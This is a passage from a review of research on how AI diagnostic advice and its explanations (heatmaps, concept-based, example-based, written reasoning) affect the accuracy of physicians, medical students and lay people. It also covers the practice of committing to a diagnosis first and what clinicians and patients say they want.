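In the other experiment, 153 primary care physicians named up to three possible diagnoses for 12 skin images. This was much harder, and without AI their first choice was right 11.5% of the time. AI advice raised this by 21.5 percentage points on average, with a gain of 25.8 points from a plain prediction and 17.7 from a written explanation. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that clinicians "performed best when given only a model's prediction", but the difference between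 the two gains could easily be due to chance (p = 0.268).

Wrong advice hardly affected the physicians' accuracy, which Xu and colleagues take as evidence that expertise protects people from the AI's mistakes. But the physicians were right only about one time in nine, so their accuracy could not fall much. A physician who replaced her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis would have been misled without any change in her score.

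Better evidence for the value of expertise comes from 320 medical students who did the same task and followed the AI more than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong. Within both groups, people who knew more about skin disease were less likely to defer to it completely. Among the lay people, those who deferred completely, and so were the easiest to mislead, had also been less accurate to begin with (65.8%, compared with 72.5% for the rest).

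Expertise can also reduce the benefit of an explanation. In AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts*, marks on chest X-rays significantly helped emergency and internal medicine physicians but helped radiologists only slightly, possibly because the marks mainly show where to look, which radiologists already know. Yet in the 2024 melanoma study, dermatologists' gains from explanations were unrelated to their experience. Those explanations named specific features of the lesion, which even an expert may overlook.

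### Does the kind of explanation matter?

Ud Din and colleagues conclude that explanations based on examples or clinical concepts look more promising than heatmaps. Heatmaps and similar methods appeared in 37 of the 51 studies. Clinicians often liked them, but the better studies rarely found that they improved diagnosis.

Three studies of prostate MRI allow a rough comparison of two kinds of explanation. In two, with ten radiologists each, methods that highlighted parts of the image did not help, and in one of these the radiologists complained that the highlighted areas were in the wrong place. In the third, seven radiologists used an interactive system that explained its output in clinical concepts, and they understood it better and graded the scans more accurately. The systems differed in other ways too, so the concepts may not be the reason for the better results.

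The evidence for examples is also weaker than it first appears. In the most rigorous study, 118 non-experts preferred counterfactual images to two kinds of heatmap and trusted them more. But greater trust is an advantage only if people trust the model more when it is right than when it is wrong. In the dermatology experiment, when the AI was wrong, lay people who saw similar images lost more accuracy than those who saw heatmaps.

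*LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* describes a 2026 experiment by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues in which radiologists did best when a language model wrote out its reasoning step by step. A list of possible diagnoses, a more familiar format, made them more likely to follow wrong suggestions. One possible reason is that physicians can find mistakes in written reasoning, whereas a list shows them only the names of diagnoses.

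### Committing to a diagnosis first

A common recommendation is to have physicians record their own diagnosis before they see the AI's. Xu and colleagues endorse this, but their results only partly support it. By the end of the experiment, people who had seen the AI's diagnosis first were as accurate as those who had diagnosed first, but a larger share of them were right only when the AI was right. Among physicians given written explanations, that share was 19 percentage points higher when the AI came first. Each combination of explanation and order had only about 19 physicians, so the difference amounts to three or four people.

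In the study by Pesapane and colleagues, deciding before seeing the AI's advice barely protected radiologists with plain AI from wrong advice. Deciding first may also encourage under-reliance, which was more common than over-reliance among the professionals in *Calibrating Reliance*, who all decided first.

The best evidence for having professionals do their own work before using the AI comes from a small study of sleep recordings. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025) had eight professionals mark arousals, brief interruptions of sleep that help diagnose conditions such as sleep apnoea. When they used the AI to check their finished work, assistance with explanations improved their detection of arousals by about 30% more than opaque assistance did. But the checking took longer, and most of them preferred having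 the AI's help from the start.

Recording the first diagnosis is still useful, even if it doesn't prevent mistakes. It lets the hospital see how often the AI changes a physician's mind and whether the change was for the better. It also keeps physicians in practice. Sánchez cites a study in which endoscopists' detection of precancerous growths without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after their clinics began using AI routinely. The study compared two periods and had no control group, so something else may have caused the decline. Still, a hospital that never asks for an unaided opinion would not notice such a decline.

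### What clinicians say they want

Clinicians usually say that explanations are important. *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026) surveyed 33 participants, about 15% of them medical students. Of the 33, 88% agreed that explanations are important, and 64% strongly agreed. The participants then judged AI diagnoses of chest X-rays, one correct and one incorrect with each of eight kinds of explanation and with no explanation.

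On average, half of the participants trusted the wrong diagnoses. Their favourite explanation was a box around the diseased area together with a written report. It scored 4.18 out of 5 for being understandable, but even with it, 32% of their diagnoses were wrong and another 20% partly wrong. Heatmaps scored only 2.73, below no explanation at all (3.24), and led to the most wrong diagnoses. The participants were therefore right to dislike heatmaps, but many of them were still misled when given the explanation they liked best.

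Clinicians can also misjudge how well they understand an explanation. Ud Din and colleagues describe a study in which 27 ophthalmologists often understood the AI's output less well than they thought. Nicolson's participants were better judges, since most of those who found the explanations helpful had improved. Experience with an explanation can also change people's minds. The participants' average agreement that they would be comfortable using such a model fell from 4.3 out of 5 before Nicolson's study to 3.5 afterwards.

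A hospital should use surveys to find out whether explanations are confusing or too slow, and a reader study to find out whether they improve diagnosis. A seller who offers only satisfaction ratings has not shown that the explanations improve diagnosis.

### What patients want

Patients also seem to want explanations, but often for a different purpose. In *Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, Ploug, Sundby and colleagues (2021) asked roughly 1,000 adults in Denmark to choose between hypothetical AI systems. Respondents cared most that a physician remained responsible for the decision, and second most about explainability. Such a ranking depends on how much the options differ. Accuracy might have mattered much more if one system had missed twice as many cancers as another.

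People who have time to discuss the trade-off may choose differently. In *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (2021), van der Veer, Riste and colleagues describe two citizens' juries that heard from experts over several days. The jurors put accuracy ahead of explanation for diagnosing strokes and matching donated kidneys to patients, but not for hiring or criminal justice.

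These preferences differ from what physicians need from an explanation. A physician wants help deciding whether to believe a particular output, while a patient may mainly want to know that somebody has considered her case and can answer her questions, which a heatmap doesn't show.

The dermatology experiment is a reason to be cautious about showing patients the software's explanation directly. Lay people found the written version the most convincing and lost the most accuracy when it was wrong. A hospital that shows such explanations to patients should test them on patients, because physicians' results don't show how well someone without medical training can spot a mistake. Xu and colleagues suggest telling lay users how uncertain the AI is about their case and presenting its answer as preliminary information for a professional to confirm.
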